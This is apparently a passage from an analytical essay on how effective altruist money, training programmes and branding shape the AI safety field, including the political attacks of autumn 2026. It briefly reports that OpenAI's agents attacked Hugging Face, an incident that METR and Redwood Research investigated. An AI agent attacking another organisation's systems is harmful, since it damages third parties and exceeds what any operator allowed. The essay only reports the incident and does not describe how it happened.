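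The estimate could easily be far off. Computing might cost companies more than salaries do, and a broad definition of safety would add thousands of academics. But even on the narrow definition of effective altruists, their share would fall to 0.6% only if the world spent about $240 billion a year on AI safety.

The global health figure is also five years old, and effective altruists have become more generous since. Coefficient and Good Ventures have promised $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommended charities for 2026 through 2028, including $1 billion in 2026 (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). That $1 billion would be 1.4% of the 2021 total, and a slightly larger share of today's total if government aid cuts have reduced it. So the same donors are giving roughly a billion dollars to each cause in 2026. They pay for most of the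 independent work in AI safety, but their giving is a small, though useful, addition to global health funding.

### What one large donor does to a field

In 2025 all the other funders in the digest gave a total of about $154 million. If Coefficient had left, they would have needed to give more than three times as much to fill the gap. In 2026 they expect to give nearly $800 million, more than all donors, including Coefficient, gave the year before. The field could therefore lose Coefficient and still have more money than in 2025, provided the other donors give as much as they expect to and want to fund the same people.

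Losing Coefficient's funding would affect organisations very differently. The British institute and the company teams would keep their budgets. A professor would keep a salary but might lose doctoral students and computing. Redwood Research, a non-profit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, is due to receive more than $70 million from Coefficient over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, has $68 million over three years, more than twice what Coefficient gave it in the previous four, and is roughly tripling its capacity. These multi-year grants would give either organisation time to look for other donors. But both are also hiring because they have this money, and they might have to shrink a good deal if it ended.

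Some organisations have fewer funding options because they rule out certain funders on principle. METR, which received $71 million in new commitments over six months, says it refuses money from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models for testing, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*. This makes METR less dependent on the companies it evaluates and more dependent on philanthropists.

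A dominant funder also influences what researchers study, even when it gives them complete freedom after the grant. In 2025 Coefficient published a detailed request for technical proposals that listed the research directions it thought most important. The request helped Coefficient more than triple its spending on technical safety, across more than 200 grants. Researchers who needed money had a reason to choose something on the list. This helps explain Hendrycks's complaint that grantmakers had helped make interpretability fashionable.

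Coefficient closed a similar request for work on AI governance in January 2026 so that its staff could spend more time finding gaps themselves, according to a notice reproduced by Granted AI, a grants database. Because they read proposals from the whole field, they may well see needs that applicants miss, but they may also overlook things that only a specialist would notice. Berger acknowledged this danger in his letter, warning against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors" in the funder's own plan.

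Having donors with different opinions protects the field better than relying on one donor's good intentions. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, is interested in the welfare of AI systems and whether they will cooperate with one another. Small donors can fund some partisan groups and election candidates that foundations can't, because those recipients may not accept certain kinds of institutional money.

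### Money from Anthropic

Anthropic may be the largest new source of money. It went public in November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. If they spent 1% of that on AI safety each year, they would give about as much as Coefficient will in 2026.

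About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a scheme under which the company matches their donations of shares. In October the company also promised 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. It says these commitments total about 20% of its shares, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*. That would be worth about $300 billion at the listing price.

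Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. The fund's first example of a possible use is helping workers harmed by AI. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company keeps its safety research in-house because the research also has commercial value. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. By then the shares could be worth much less, or the employees could have found other causes. At least one founder is giving to a savings programme for American children.

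If a reasonable part of the money does reach AI safety, the field should depend less on Moskovitz and Tuna. An applicant whom Coefficient turned down could ask hundreds of newly rich engineers for funding. Berger said in July that he did not expect Coefficient to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role".

But many separate donors can depend on one share price. If Anthropic's shares fell by 80%, the founders, the staff and the Public Benefit Fund would all have less to give at once. Other AI companies' shares would probably fall too, and with them the endowment of the OpenAI Foundation. Effective altruists lost funding when FTX collapsed amid fraud, and a fall in share prices could have a similar effect without any fraud. Matt Reardon, who has worked as an adviser at 80,000 Hours, compares the present mood to that of 2022, when FTX made almost any plausible project seem affordable. He notes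 that people worried about a cryptocurrency bubble then, as they worry about an AI bubble now.

Berger has predicted that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is therefore coming to depend on how much those companies are worth. A serious accident would probably lower the companies' value, so donors might have to cut grants just when outside investigators were most needed.

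New donors would also have a conflict of interest, as earlier donors did. Campos and Schiff report that Peter Thiel was MIRI's lead donor when Yudkowsky introduced him to the founders of DeepMind, and that Thiel became the company's first investor. Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic. He and Tuna moved their stake to a non-profit in 2025, and Forbes later estimated it at up to 0.8% of the company, which would be worth as much as $12 billion at the listing price.

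In September 2026 a Substack writer, Kevin Bass, alleged that this stake compromised METR, because Moskovitz's philanthropy supports METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models. Protos reported the claim without having checked it. Moskovitz replied that he gets no personal benefit from the shares, and Berger said the shares had not gone to Coefficient. The story soon became useful to the movement's political opponents.

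Moskovitz's answer deals with greed, but even a philanthropist who wants to cure malaria or prevent a catastrophe can do more if Anthropic prospers, and so might be reluctant to see a damaging evaluation. This doesn't show that METR has ever softened a finding. But an evaluator's reputation depends on people believing that it would publish bad news, and outsiders can't easily judge whether it would when they don't know which non-profit holds the shares. The OpenAI Foundation has a more direct conflict, because it owns a large part of OpenAI and one of OpenAI's founders runs the team that makes its AI grants.

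Charities outside AI may acquire a similar interest. Coefficient has promised future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments to a charity that distributes bed nets, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

Donors could reduce these conflicts by selling their AI shares early and putting the money into ordinary investments, which would also protect their grantees from a crash in AI shares. They would give up any further gains, and Anthropic's staff must wait until spring to sell most of their shares. METR and other evaluators must decide sooner whether to accept gifts from engineers at AI companies, because a rule against taking money from the companies does not settle that question.

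## How people enter AI safety work

Effective altruist donors also pay for much of the training that brings people into AI safety, and that training has grown very fast. A spring 2026 review of the field's talent shortage projected that technical research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, about twice as many as worked in the whole field in September 2025. Typically, someone hears about AI risk online, takes an introductory course, joins a local group, wins a fellowship and then looks for a job. A newcomer can now do all of this without hearing much about effective altruism.

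### From first contact to first job

According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, many people first come across AI safety through podcasts, videos or *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress. 80,000 Hours makes some of these podcasts and videos, so people may still first hear about AI safety from an organisation with roots in effective altruism, whether or not they know it.

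The next step is usually a course, often one from BlueDot Impact. BlueDot began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge. Its first AI safety course, in 2022, had 400 participants, and by November 2026 more than 10,000 people had taken its free online courses in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. It has given $12.6 million to people who want to change careers or start projects. BlueDot's *About us* describes all this without mentioning effective altruism. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, 38 leaders of AI safety organisations suggested how job hunters could improve their skills, and mentioned BlueDot's courses more often than any other programme.

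Students can also join a university group. MIT AI Alignment runs reading groups and workshops, supports student research, and holds weekend retreats each semester with its Harvard counterpart. It doesn't mention effective altruism when describing itself, but it appears on the Effective Altruism Forum's list of groups. Its funding is also linked to effective altruism. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2024) records a $1.17 million grant, recommended by Open Philanthropy, for the running costs of the Harvard and MIT groups. People who have left university can meet others at shared offices such as Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London, or attend a short bootcamp. ML4Good (2026) takes about 20 people at a time for nine days and prefers applicants who have taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course or a local group's events.

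Fellowships are much harder to get into. The best known is MATS, which pairs junior researchers with mentors from organisations such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for about three months. MATS had 2,203 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort and made 126 offers, or 5.7% (*How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2026). A language model scored the applications, and mentors then chose from the 804 people who remained. In an earlier, undated comment, Ryan Kidd of MATS put its acceptance rate at about 15%. The talent review found that many fellowships now accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

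The MATS fellowship is expanding from two cohorts a year to three. For the winter 2027 cohort, it offers a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 of computing, and free housing and food. MATS does not mention effective altruism on its application page, and it has recruited on both the Effective Altruism Forum and a mailing list for language researchers. There are also perhaps 15 to 20 fellowships for policy and governance work. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists Google DeepMind, the US Senate and Britain's AI Security Institute among the places its alumni went that year.

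Some MATS fellows go straight into jobs. Others apply for another six months of funding, and about 80% of those who apply get it. Of the people who finished MATS before 2026, 75% now work in what MATS calls AI alignment, transparency and security.

### How much difference the programmes make

Even if a high share of a programme's alumni work in AI safety, the programme may not be the reason. MATS accepts about one in 17 applicants, and many of those it accepts would probably have found work in AI safety anyway. Measuring a programme's effect would require comparing its graduates with similar people who did not take part.

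*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) looked at 17 programmes and found no such comparison at any of them. Only two published the response rate for the survey behind their results. BlueDot claimed that a quarter of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but did not define the term or explain how it arrived at the figure.

An older evaluation of BlueDot's 2022 alignment course was more informative. It found 123 graduates working roughly full-time on AI safety, or 37% of the cohort. Eighteen of them were already doing so when the course began. BlueDot used the others' original career plans and later survey answers to estimate that 20 would not have entered the field without the course and that it had helped the remaining 85 in some way. By that estimate, the course was decisive for about 6% of the cohort, which may still be good value for a cheap course.

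MATS also surveys its alumni about what helped them. Of 123 respondents in 2025, 32 named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS (2026) warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer. If the answers are roughly right, though, much of what a fellowship provides is evidence to employers that a person is worth hiring. That evidence saves employers time, but it may change who gets a job more than how many people do useful work.

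The programmes could find out more with little extra work, because they already score their applicants. They could compare those who only just got in with those who only just missed out, and check a few years later where both groups work. MATS's data suggest that the two groups would be very similar. Across three cohorts, the information in applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. A coding test predicted who would get in but not how well they would do, and references from AI safety organisations helped applicants more than other references did. MATS (2026) concludes that selection is "fundamentally noisy".

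In the discussion of the 17 programmes, a member of MATS's staff objected to admitting people by lottery because mentors are volunteers who want the best candidates and AI may become extremely powerful within a few years. This is a reasonable objection to a lottery but not to following up past applicants, which wouldn't change any admissions. A better objection is that most of the benefit may come from two or three exceptional people in each cohort, and comparing borderline candidates would reveal little about those people.

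### How many came through effective altruism

It is hard to find out how many people in AI safety came through effective altruism. In *How to become an AI safety researcher*, an older set of interviews, every researcher knew of effective altruism or the rationalist community, and most were active in at least one. Three said Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was particularly important in their decision to work on AI safety, and three said the same of 80,000 Hours' articles. But the interviewers may well have found these people through the same communities.

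Open Philanthropy ran bigger surveys in 2020 and 2023, asking a few hundred people, including staff at AI companies and safety organisations, what had influenced their careers. According to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, which describes both surveys, one purpose was to evaluate Open Philanthropy's own grants. Eli Rose, who wrote up the 2020 survey, said that most invitations went to people whom his team or its advisers knew and expected to do an unusual amount of good. The survey also favoured people who were likely to have been influenced recently. This is a sensible way for a funder to learn which of its grants worked, but it can't show what share of the whole field came through effective altruism, because a funder within effective altruism is likely to know the people the movement reached.

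The share of newcomers who enter AI safety through effective altruism has very likely fallen, but the best evidence is indirect and nobody seems to have measured by how much. In 2021 and 2022, the field and the movement's AI wing were probably made up of much the same people. Since then, BlueDot's intake has grown enormously, and most new safety papers come from outside the known organisations. An organiser at Carnegie Mellon noticed in 2023 that AI safety events and effective altruism events drew mostly different people. BlueDot and MATS could help measure the change by asking every applicant where they first heard about AI risk and publishing the answers each year.

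### The student groups at Harvard and MIT

The most influential evidence that AI safety can recruit without effective altruism came from universities that had both kinds of group. *AI safety field building vs EA CB* compared them after the 2022–23 academic year. At MIT, the AI safety programmes received about five times as many applications as the effective altruism ones, although the organisers had advertised both about equally. The gap was wider among applicants with relevant backgrounds. The AI safety activities attracted around two dozen people who had significant research experience or had won or done very well in international science, mathematics and research competitions. Very few such people took part in the effective altruism activities. The author thought that groups at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge had seen similar but slightly smaller ratios.

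*Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, from late 2022, describes how the organisers recruited students. They presented alignment mainly as an interesting technical problem that was also extremely important, and advertised in advanced mathematics and computer science classes. They also asked students to recommend the programme to their friends. More than 230 people applied for the introductory course at the two universities, about 130 enrolled, and about 60 were still attending near the end of the semester. Participants particularly liked the recent research on what happens inside AI models, but the course did not reach it until the seventh week, after many had left.

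The fivefold difference is easy to overinterpret because students chose which programme to apply to, and those who already like programming are more likely to choose one about AI. The organisers were also judging their own work, and they published no matching completion figures for the effective altruism programmes.

Growing public interest in AI is another possible explanation. The Harvard Crimson reported in March 2023 that the Harvard group was expanding as concern about AI rose. Public interest can't be the whole explanation, because the groups had recruited their 230 applicants before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, but it may have raised the ratio for the full year. The collapse of FTX that same month may also have put some students off effective altruism.

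The groups also had resources that most universities lack. More than a dozen organisers each worked over ten hours a week, several of them close to full-time, and nearly all the discussion leaders had done research on AI safety. Harvard's group had an office but MIT's didn't, and far more of MIT's participants dropped out. The organisers thought the missing office might be one reason, along with a late start and fewer groups of friends joining together. A student copying the programme alone at a smaller university is unlikely to get the same result.

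### Where recruitment money should go

In June 2023, effective altruists argued on the Forum about whether to move money from general groups to AI safety groups. One of them, who wrote the MIT comparison, wanted to move some of it. Running an AI safety group teaches its organisers about AI, so they can later switch to research or policy. Paying for offices and salaries is also less awkward when the group doesn't present itself as a charity. Its members still learn much of what effective altruism teaches, because they have to decide which risks matter most and what work would reduce them.

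In *Where on the continuum of pure EA to pure AIS should you be?*, McCurdy (2023) replied that she was unsure which kind of group was more valuable, but doubted that the early successes of AI safety groups would generalise. Those successes came from groups about a year old, at top universities, with generous funding and exceptionally committed organisers. Effective altruism groups had lasted longer and had influenced almost everyone at a recent meeting of student organisers, as one would expect at such a meeting. She also thought that someone who cares mainly about doing good might run an excellent effective altruism group but only a mediocre AI safety group.

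McCurdy was also cautious because effective altruism groups had crowded out almost all the university groups once devoted to 80,000 Hours or Giving What We Can, and AI safety groups could do the same to effective altruism groups. Her rough proposal was that the 5 to 15 universities that matter most for AI should have both a strong AI safety group and an effective altruism group where students could keep asking which problem to work on.

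In *On focusing resources more on particular fields vs. EA per se*, Koehler (2023) argued that it is useful to have people who are willing to change cause. People who join effective altruism often try to stay open about what they will work on, so they can still move to a cause with a strong argument years later. If donors build separate fields instead, recruits are more likely to stay where they started, so it matters much more that donors choose the right fields at the start. Small and strange problems that don't yet have a field would also get less attention. But Koehler accepted that these advantages shrink if people have become justifiably confident that AI is the most pressing problem, and favoured moving a modest amount of money to particular fields.

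Two readers disagreed about which kind of group makes people think more clearly. One pointed out that an organisation devoted to a single cause has little reason to admit that its cause has become less important, especially when it is raising money. The other thought that people can discuss effective altruism in the abstract for years while wrongly believing they are doing good, whereas someone working on a concrete problem finds out sooner when an idea is wrong. This second point applies better to causes with quick results than to AI safety, where it may take years to learn whether research has made a catastrophe less likely.

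Another reader estimated that an 18-year-old, unless exceptional, needs at least five years before contributing much to AI safety. If AI is most likely to improve explosively in the next ten years, half of that period will have passed by then. The reader saw this as a reason to favour effective altruism groups on campus. If AI develops slowly, their members can switch to whatever matters most in twenty years, and they will have recruited others in the meantime.

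One reply was that five years might be right for technical research but was too long for organising a petition or gathering support for a protest. Another was that being able to change direction may matter more when AI arrives quickly. If people had only a year between the first conscious AI system and irreversible decisions about how to treat such systems, a movement whose members are willing to drop what they are doing could respond in time, whereas with a century to prepare, an academic field would form by itself.

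The argument about age has become stronger since 2023. Someone who was 18 then is 21 now and might only now be applying for fellowships, while AI agents have begun to do some of the routine research junior people used to do. The argument applies less to groups such as those at Harvard and MIT, which also attracted graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. If AI safety groups want to help soon, they should probably spend more of their time on people at those career stages.

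Recruitment might backfire, because some people who learn about AI through a safety group go on to make AI more capable. Several commenters knew people who had done so because they couldn't get a job in safety, and some MATS participants joked about having to do the same. The MIT comparison guessed, with little confidence, that the groups produced about one typical capabilities researcher for every 20 typical safety researchers. Others thought the true ratio was worse, and it will probably worsen if the fellowships keep expanding faster than the jobs.

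### The jobs that stay empty

AI safety organisations still struggle to fill many posts, even though thousands of people are trying to enter the field. According to the spring 2026 talent review, this is because training programmes mostly produce junior researchers, while the organisations mostly lack other kinds of staff.

In technical research, employers are short of senior people who can work independently and supervise newcomers. Research managers are particularly hard to find, although a good manager need not be a great researcher. Computer security specialists are also in strong demand. In one analysis, nearly half the jobs at AI companies on 80,000 Hours' board required security skills, yet very few programmes teach them to people entering AI safety. In policy, employers seem to want experienced political operators and people who understand both the technology and government, but they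 have published very little about their needs.

The most serious shortage may be of people who can run organisations. Without a good head of operations, a research group may be unable to hire its next five researchers. These jobs often attract hundreds of applicants, but almost none meet the requirements. Employers want someone who has managed a growing organisation and also cares about AI risk, but they usually have to choose between committed beginners and experienced outsiders. Grantmakers are scarce too, with only 30 to 60 working on AI safety worldwide. A shortage of founders and leaders is less certain, since the evidence is mostly anecdotal.

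Effective altruism's student groups were unlikely to supply many of these people, because they recruit the young. They are somewhat better at supplying people to run courses, fellowships and local groups, since organising an effective altruism group is similar work. But the reviewer, who came to AI safety that way, found the move long and difficult, and made it with the help of a six-month fellowship. Most fellowships choose people for their research ability, so a talented administrator may be able to enter the field only through friends. MATS added a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026, which should help a little.

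The reviewer had been in the field for only four months and relied heavily on what MATS and Coefficient Giving had published, so the list may reflect those organisations' needs more than everyone else's. It still suggests that a separate AI safety field would have to recruit differently. A 45-year-old security engineer is unlikely to join a student movement first, but many employers look for signs that an applicant cares about the mission, such as years in effective altruism. If the field recruits mainly from other professions, employers will need another way to judge commitment, or will have to decide that it matters less for some jobs.

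### A broader public base

Some people think the field has been recruiting from too small a part of the population. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* ("normies" are ordinary people outside the subculture) made this case in April 2026. For years, researchers, company executives and officials discussed AI risk largely among themselves because they feared that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. The fear had some basis, since Bostrom's book helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. But keeping the discussion so narrow left the public with no obvious way to act on its worries about AI, and lobbyists, populist politicians and a few violent people have since filled the gap.

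Transformer suggests starting with what people already fear, such as job losses, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. An NBC News poll found that American voters viewed AI even less favourably, on balance, than ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. People who join a campaign over jobs might come to worry about losing control of AI as well. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, said of people's immediate worries, "It doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. This approach would require the established AI safety organisations to give up some control over the message. They have long feared that legislators would then deal with the other problems and forget about extinction.

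Protest groups already recruit from the public, though so far on a small scale. In March 2026, a march called Stop the AI Race gathered outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Estimates of the crowd ranged from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred, most of them white men. One demand was that the heads of AI companies commit to pausing if everyone else does. PauseAI, the best-known protest group, also has a public Discord forum. MATS, by contrast, tests its applicants and contacts their referees.

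An open group can't choose who joins. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. He had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's forum over the previous two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence, and a few dozen messages do not make the group responsible for him. But a bigger movement would attract more people its organisers barely know, so it would need organisers experienced enough to notice when someone was becoming dangerous.

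The poll shows that many Americans dislike AI, but the size of the march suggests that very few will yet spend a Saturday protesting about superintelligence. A campaign about jobs would probably draw more people, but some of them would be satisfied with retraining schemes and never move on to extinction risk. Leicht's warning that a popular movement could do more harm than good is hard to dismiss, because nobody can be sure what such a movement would end up demanding. A mass movement also can't provide research managers or security engineers, though it might provide the political operators, since people who have run union campaigns or local elections already have experience that a fellowship for 22-year-olds can't teach.

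## The effective altruism label in public and in politics

Within a small community, a label such as "effective altruist" helps strangers trust one another. A grantmaker who meets an effective altruist at a conference can guess what that person has read and how they make decisions. Outsiders guess too, but with much less information, and they may assume that an effective altruist shares every opinion they have heard another one express. A researcher who warns the public about AI under that label may therefore have to answer questions about shrimp welfare, even if she only wants safer AI.

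The name had drawbacks before FTX collapsed. Civil servants and charity workers can take "effective" to imply that they are not, and "altruism" is a poor description of wanting to avoid being killed. After the collapse, the label also reminded people of a famous fraud. In a report on its work in 2025, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) describes "downward spirals" that might have ended the movement. CEA would find it hard to drop the label because it is part of the organisation's own name, but most of the AI safety experts whom CEA's staff surveyed in 2023 thought AI safety organisations should drop it.

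### Anthropic's distance from the movement

Anthropic's leaders have also distanced themselves from the effective altruism label. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write the principles that guide Anthropic's Claude models, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Curi and Caputo (2026) quote both remarks in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* and note that Dario Amodei has also told interviewers he is not a member of the movement.

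Anthropic's ties to effective altruism are nonetheless well documented, and go beyond Daniela Amodei's marriage to Karnofsky and the early money from Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) cites Time magazine's finding that the company's early staff and funders had deep connections to the movement. AFP's report in Khaleej Times describes Dario Amodei as "considered a key figure" in the movement's early days, but doesn't say who considers him one.

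The denials and the ties are compatible. Effective altruism has no membership list, so Amodei can truthfully deny being a member whatever his friends and investors believe. His sister rejected only the term, not a set of ideas. But people who hear such a denial may conclude there is no connection, and then feel misled when they learn whom she married.

### What people think of the names

In early 2025, few Americans knew enough about effective altruism to have an opinion of it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the movement, surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April. Twelve per cent claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but 8% claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. The researchers also asked people to explain effective altruism in their own words, and estimated from the answers that only 1–2%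 of Americans could give even a rough account.

Of those who could, 65–70% viewed the movement favourably and 20–28% unfavourably. People who had also heard of FTX rated it lower, at roughly 4.5 compared with 5.5. This fits the theory that the scandal hurt the name, but 1–2% of the sample is only about 55 to 110 people, and those who follow financial news may be more sceptical in general.

The researchers then gave everyone else a short description of the movement, which mentioned comparing charities and named global poverty, factory farming and AI. 57% responded positively and 7% negatively. The description was liked by 67% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans, and opinion had become slightly less favorable since 2024, mostly among Republicans. Effective altruism was already somewhat less popular on the right before Trump's officials attacked it, but few people on either side disliked it.

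"AI safety" may be a slightly more popular name than "effective altruism". In one of three pilot experiments that Rethink Priorities published in November 2024, about 1,200 British adults rated several names, each with a short description. AI safety, pandemic preparedness and "global catastrophic risk reduction" scored highest. Effective altruism scored marginally lower, about the same as action on climate change, and longtermism scored lowest by a wide margin. The result was hard to predict. A prediction market had given a 72% chance that people would prefer "effective giving" to AI safety.

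The wording of a message may matter as much as the name. In another of the experiments, about 1,400 Americans saw either a mild or a more alarming description of each cause. The mild description of AI risk mentioned making AI safe through research and regulation, and the alarming one mentioned human extinction. People generally preferred the milder descriptions, although the wording made no difference for some causes.

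These experiments give AI safety groups a strong reason to avoid the word "longtermism" but only a weak one to avoid "effective altruism". The experiments were small, and participants rated ideas in the abstract, not organisations they had read about in the news. Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest donor, also had an interest in the subject and gave Rethink Priorities $88,240 to test how the public responds to different branding. Most importantly, the research took place before the autumn of 2026, when many Americans probably first heard of effective altruism from people trying to turn them against it.

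### The attacks of autumn 2026

Trump's allies had criticised effective altruism before. By November 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, was complaining about a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of groups that he accused of pushing for regulation. A defender of the movement disputed the idea that it was a cult, telling the Fortune reporter Eva Roytburg (2025) that it was devoted to saving 50,000 lives a year.

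Anthropic was already in trouble with the government. It had refused to let the armed forces use its models for some purposes, and Trump had ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company. Relations improved a little in April 2026, when the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Dario Amodei to discuss topics including the company's new Mythos model, according to ThePrint.

The dispute widened after OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A week later, employees of the leading American AI companies asked the government to slow the automation of AI development in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, publicly resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* credits him with prompting the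 heads of AI companies to call for a slowdown. Amodei published his call four days after Coxon resigned, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it.

Trump responded on 14 September by telling Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the robots will not be taking over", and he called the idea a hoax. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" over a picture of the president saluting. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the movement and the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. His boss, Pete Hegseth, used the phrase "defective altruism", according to The Economist's leader in Hindustan Times. By 17 September, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) was describing an organised effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

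Critics outside the government included Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, who compared concern about AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. In both, he wrote, a few enlightened people claim special knowledge of the future and conclude that they must restrict everyone else for their own good. ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026) quotes his post at length.

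In the week of 21 September, a memo about effective altruism began circulating in the White House. Its author accused the movement of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and of putting "shrimp over families". The memo named both Amodeis among the people who had built the movement's network, under the heading "The Anthropic knot". It also listed things likely to offend conservatives, such as abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, but did not directly connect them to Dario Amodei.

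News organisations disagree about where the memo came from. AFP calls it "a White House memo", but Curi and Caputo, who obtained a copy for Axios, attribute it to a political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House. They are the better source, because they had the document and AFP did not explain its description. AFP may have meant that White House staff were passing it around. The memo is therefore good evidence of what someone close to Trump wanted his staff to believe, but not a statement of government policy.

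Effective altruists mostly responded by explaining themselves. Peter Singer, whose argument about the drowning child inspired the movement, at first thought the Defense Department's slogan was satire. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, he cites GiveWell's estimate that donations to the charities it recommends will save more than 340,000 lives. He adds that Alan Turing warned about intelligent machines in the 1950s, long before people identified as effective altruists.

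Zachary Robinson of CEA told AFP that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misunderstand them. He wanted to open up rather than retreat, because people had become curious. He also said it would be false to equate effective altruism with AI safety. He had taken this position before the attacks, writing "EA is not AI safety" in August 2024 as CEA's new chief executive.

Effective altruism also drew criticism from outside the right. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Axios that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy". The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* mocked the administration's campaign but argued that the movement's reasoning lets very rich people present their pursuit of money and power as a moral duty. People who dislike billionaires can therefore distrust the label, as can people who dislike regulation.

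The campaign doesn't seem to have reassured Americans about AI. In an October poll for ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 57% said AI was bad for society and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Even among Republicans, 24% saw a high risk of extinction. But a single poll can't show whether the campaign changed anyone's mind, and these questions were about AI, not effective altruism.

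The November midterm elections are equally hard to interpret. The political action committee Tomorrow Together, which backs candidates who want to regulate AI and data centres, won all six races in which it spent money. The Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* treats this as good news for regulation but notes that voters also cared about the cost of living, corruption and a war. Voters were clearer about data centres, favouring restrictions or rejecting new developments in 44 of 45 local and state votes with complete counts. But these votes don't necessarily show concern about superintelligence, because people can also oppose a data centre over noise and electricity bills.

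### Tracing money, jobs and friendships

Two conservative investigations that autumn tried to show that the warnings about AI came from one network. After Coxon's resignation, a Substack writer known as DataRepublican announced a map of effective altruism's connections. DataRepublican credited Kevin Bass, who had accused METR of a conflict of interest, with being the first to trace the funding.

DataRepublican also repeated the familiar objection that even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs everything else in effective altruists' calculations, and concluded that they would feel justified in stopping AI "by any means necessary". But effective altruists disagree about whether anyone should stop AI, as the small Forum poll showed.

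The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, published a more detailed investigation on 29 October, alleging a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win support for a slowdown. The reporters started with the organisations involved in the summer's events. Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI had helped with *Pacing the Frontier*, which the Review says 1,300 employees signed, and METR and Redwood Research had investigated the Hugging Face attack. The reporters then looked for links between these groups' staff and effective altruism, including grants, past jobs, Forum accounts, political donations and romantic relationships.

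Some of these connections are real and important. The Review lists Coefficient Giving among Redwood's largest donors, and Coefficient's own account of its grants confirms this, with more than $70 million promised over two years. The Review also traces METR to the Alignment Research Center and its founder, Paul Christiano. CEA credits effective altruism's money and organising with helping both organisations. METR and Redwood were independent of OpenAI when they investigated its agents, but readers of their report have good reason to want to know that neither was independent of the community that had been warning about such agents for years.

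Other links are wrong or prove very little. The Review claims that Jaan Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute, but he co-founded it and Max Tegmark leads it. It notes that Guidelight's Page Hedley worked at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund. By the Review's own dates, Hedley was a director at Longview from 2024 to 2025, after the fund had collapsed. The Review also links Redwood to FTX through a woman who had dated both one of Redwood's founders and Bankman-Fried.

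An account on the Effective Altruism Forum is weak evidence too, since anyone can open one and people use the Forum to criticise the movement as well as to support it. The account that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, opened in 2014 is stronger evidence because she also started an effective altruism society at Exeter the next year.

A deeper problem is that the Review had no comparison group. Effective altruists supply most of the donations to AI safety, so almost any independent organisation in the field will be one or two steps from Coefficient, whether or not its staff are secretly coordinating. The same method would link the Review to the network it describes, because Peter Thiel co-founded the newspaper in 1987 and was once MIRI's lead donor, but nobody would conclude from this that the Review is part of that network.

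The timing of Coxon's resignation is better evidence of planning. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his thread on X, from an account less than a week old. Encode's general counsel was among three people who reposted the thread within 15 minutes. Coxon clearly spoke to a journalist in advance, and he may have told some allies. But people who resign in protest often do this, and planning one man's publicity doesn't show that anyone directed congressmen, researchers and rival chief executives for two months. To show that, the Review would need messages between the groups, or a grant that required its recipient to support a slowdown.

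### Whether another name would have helped

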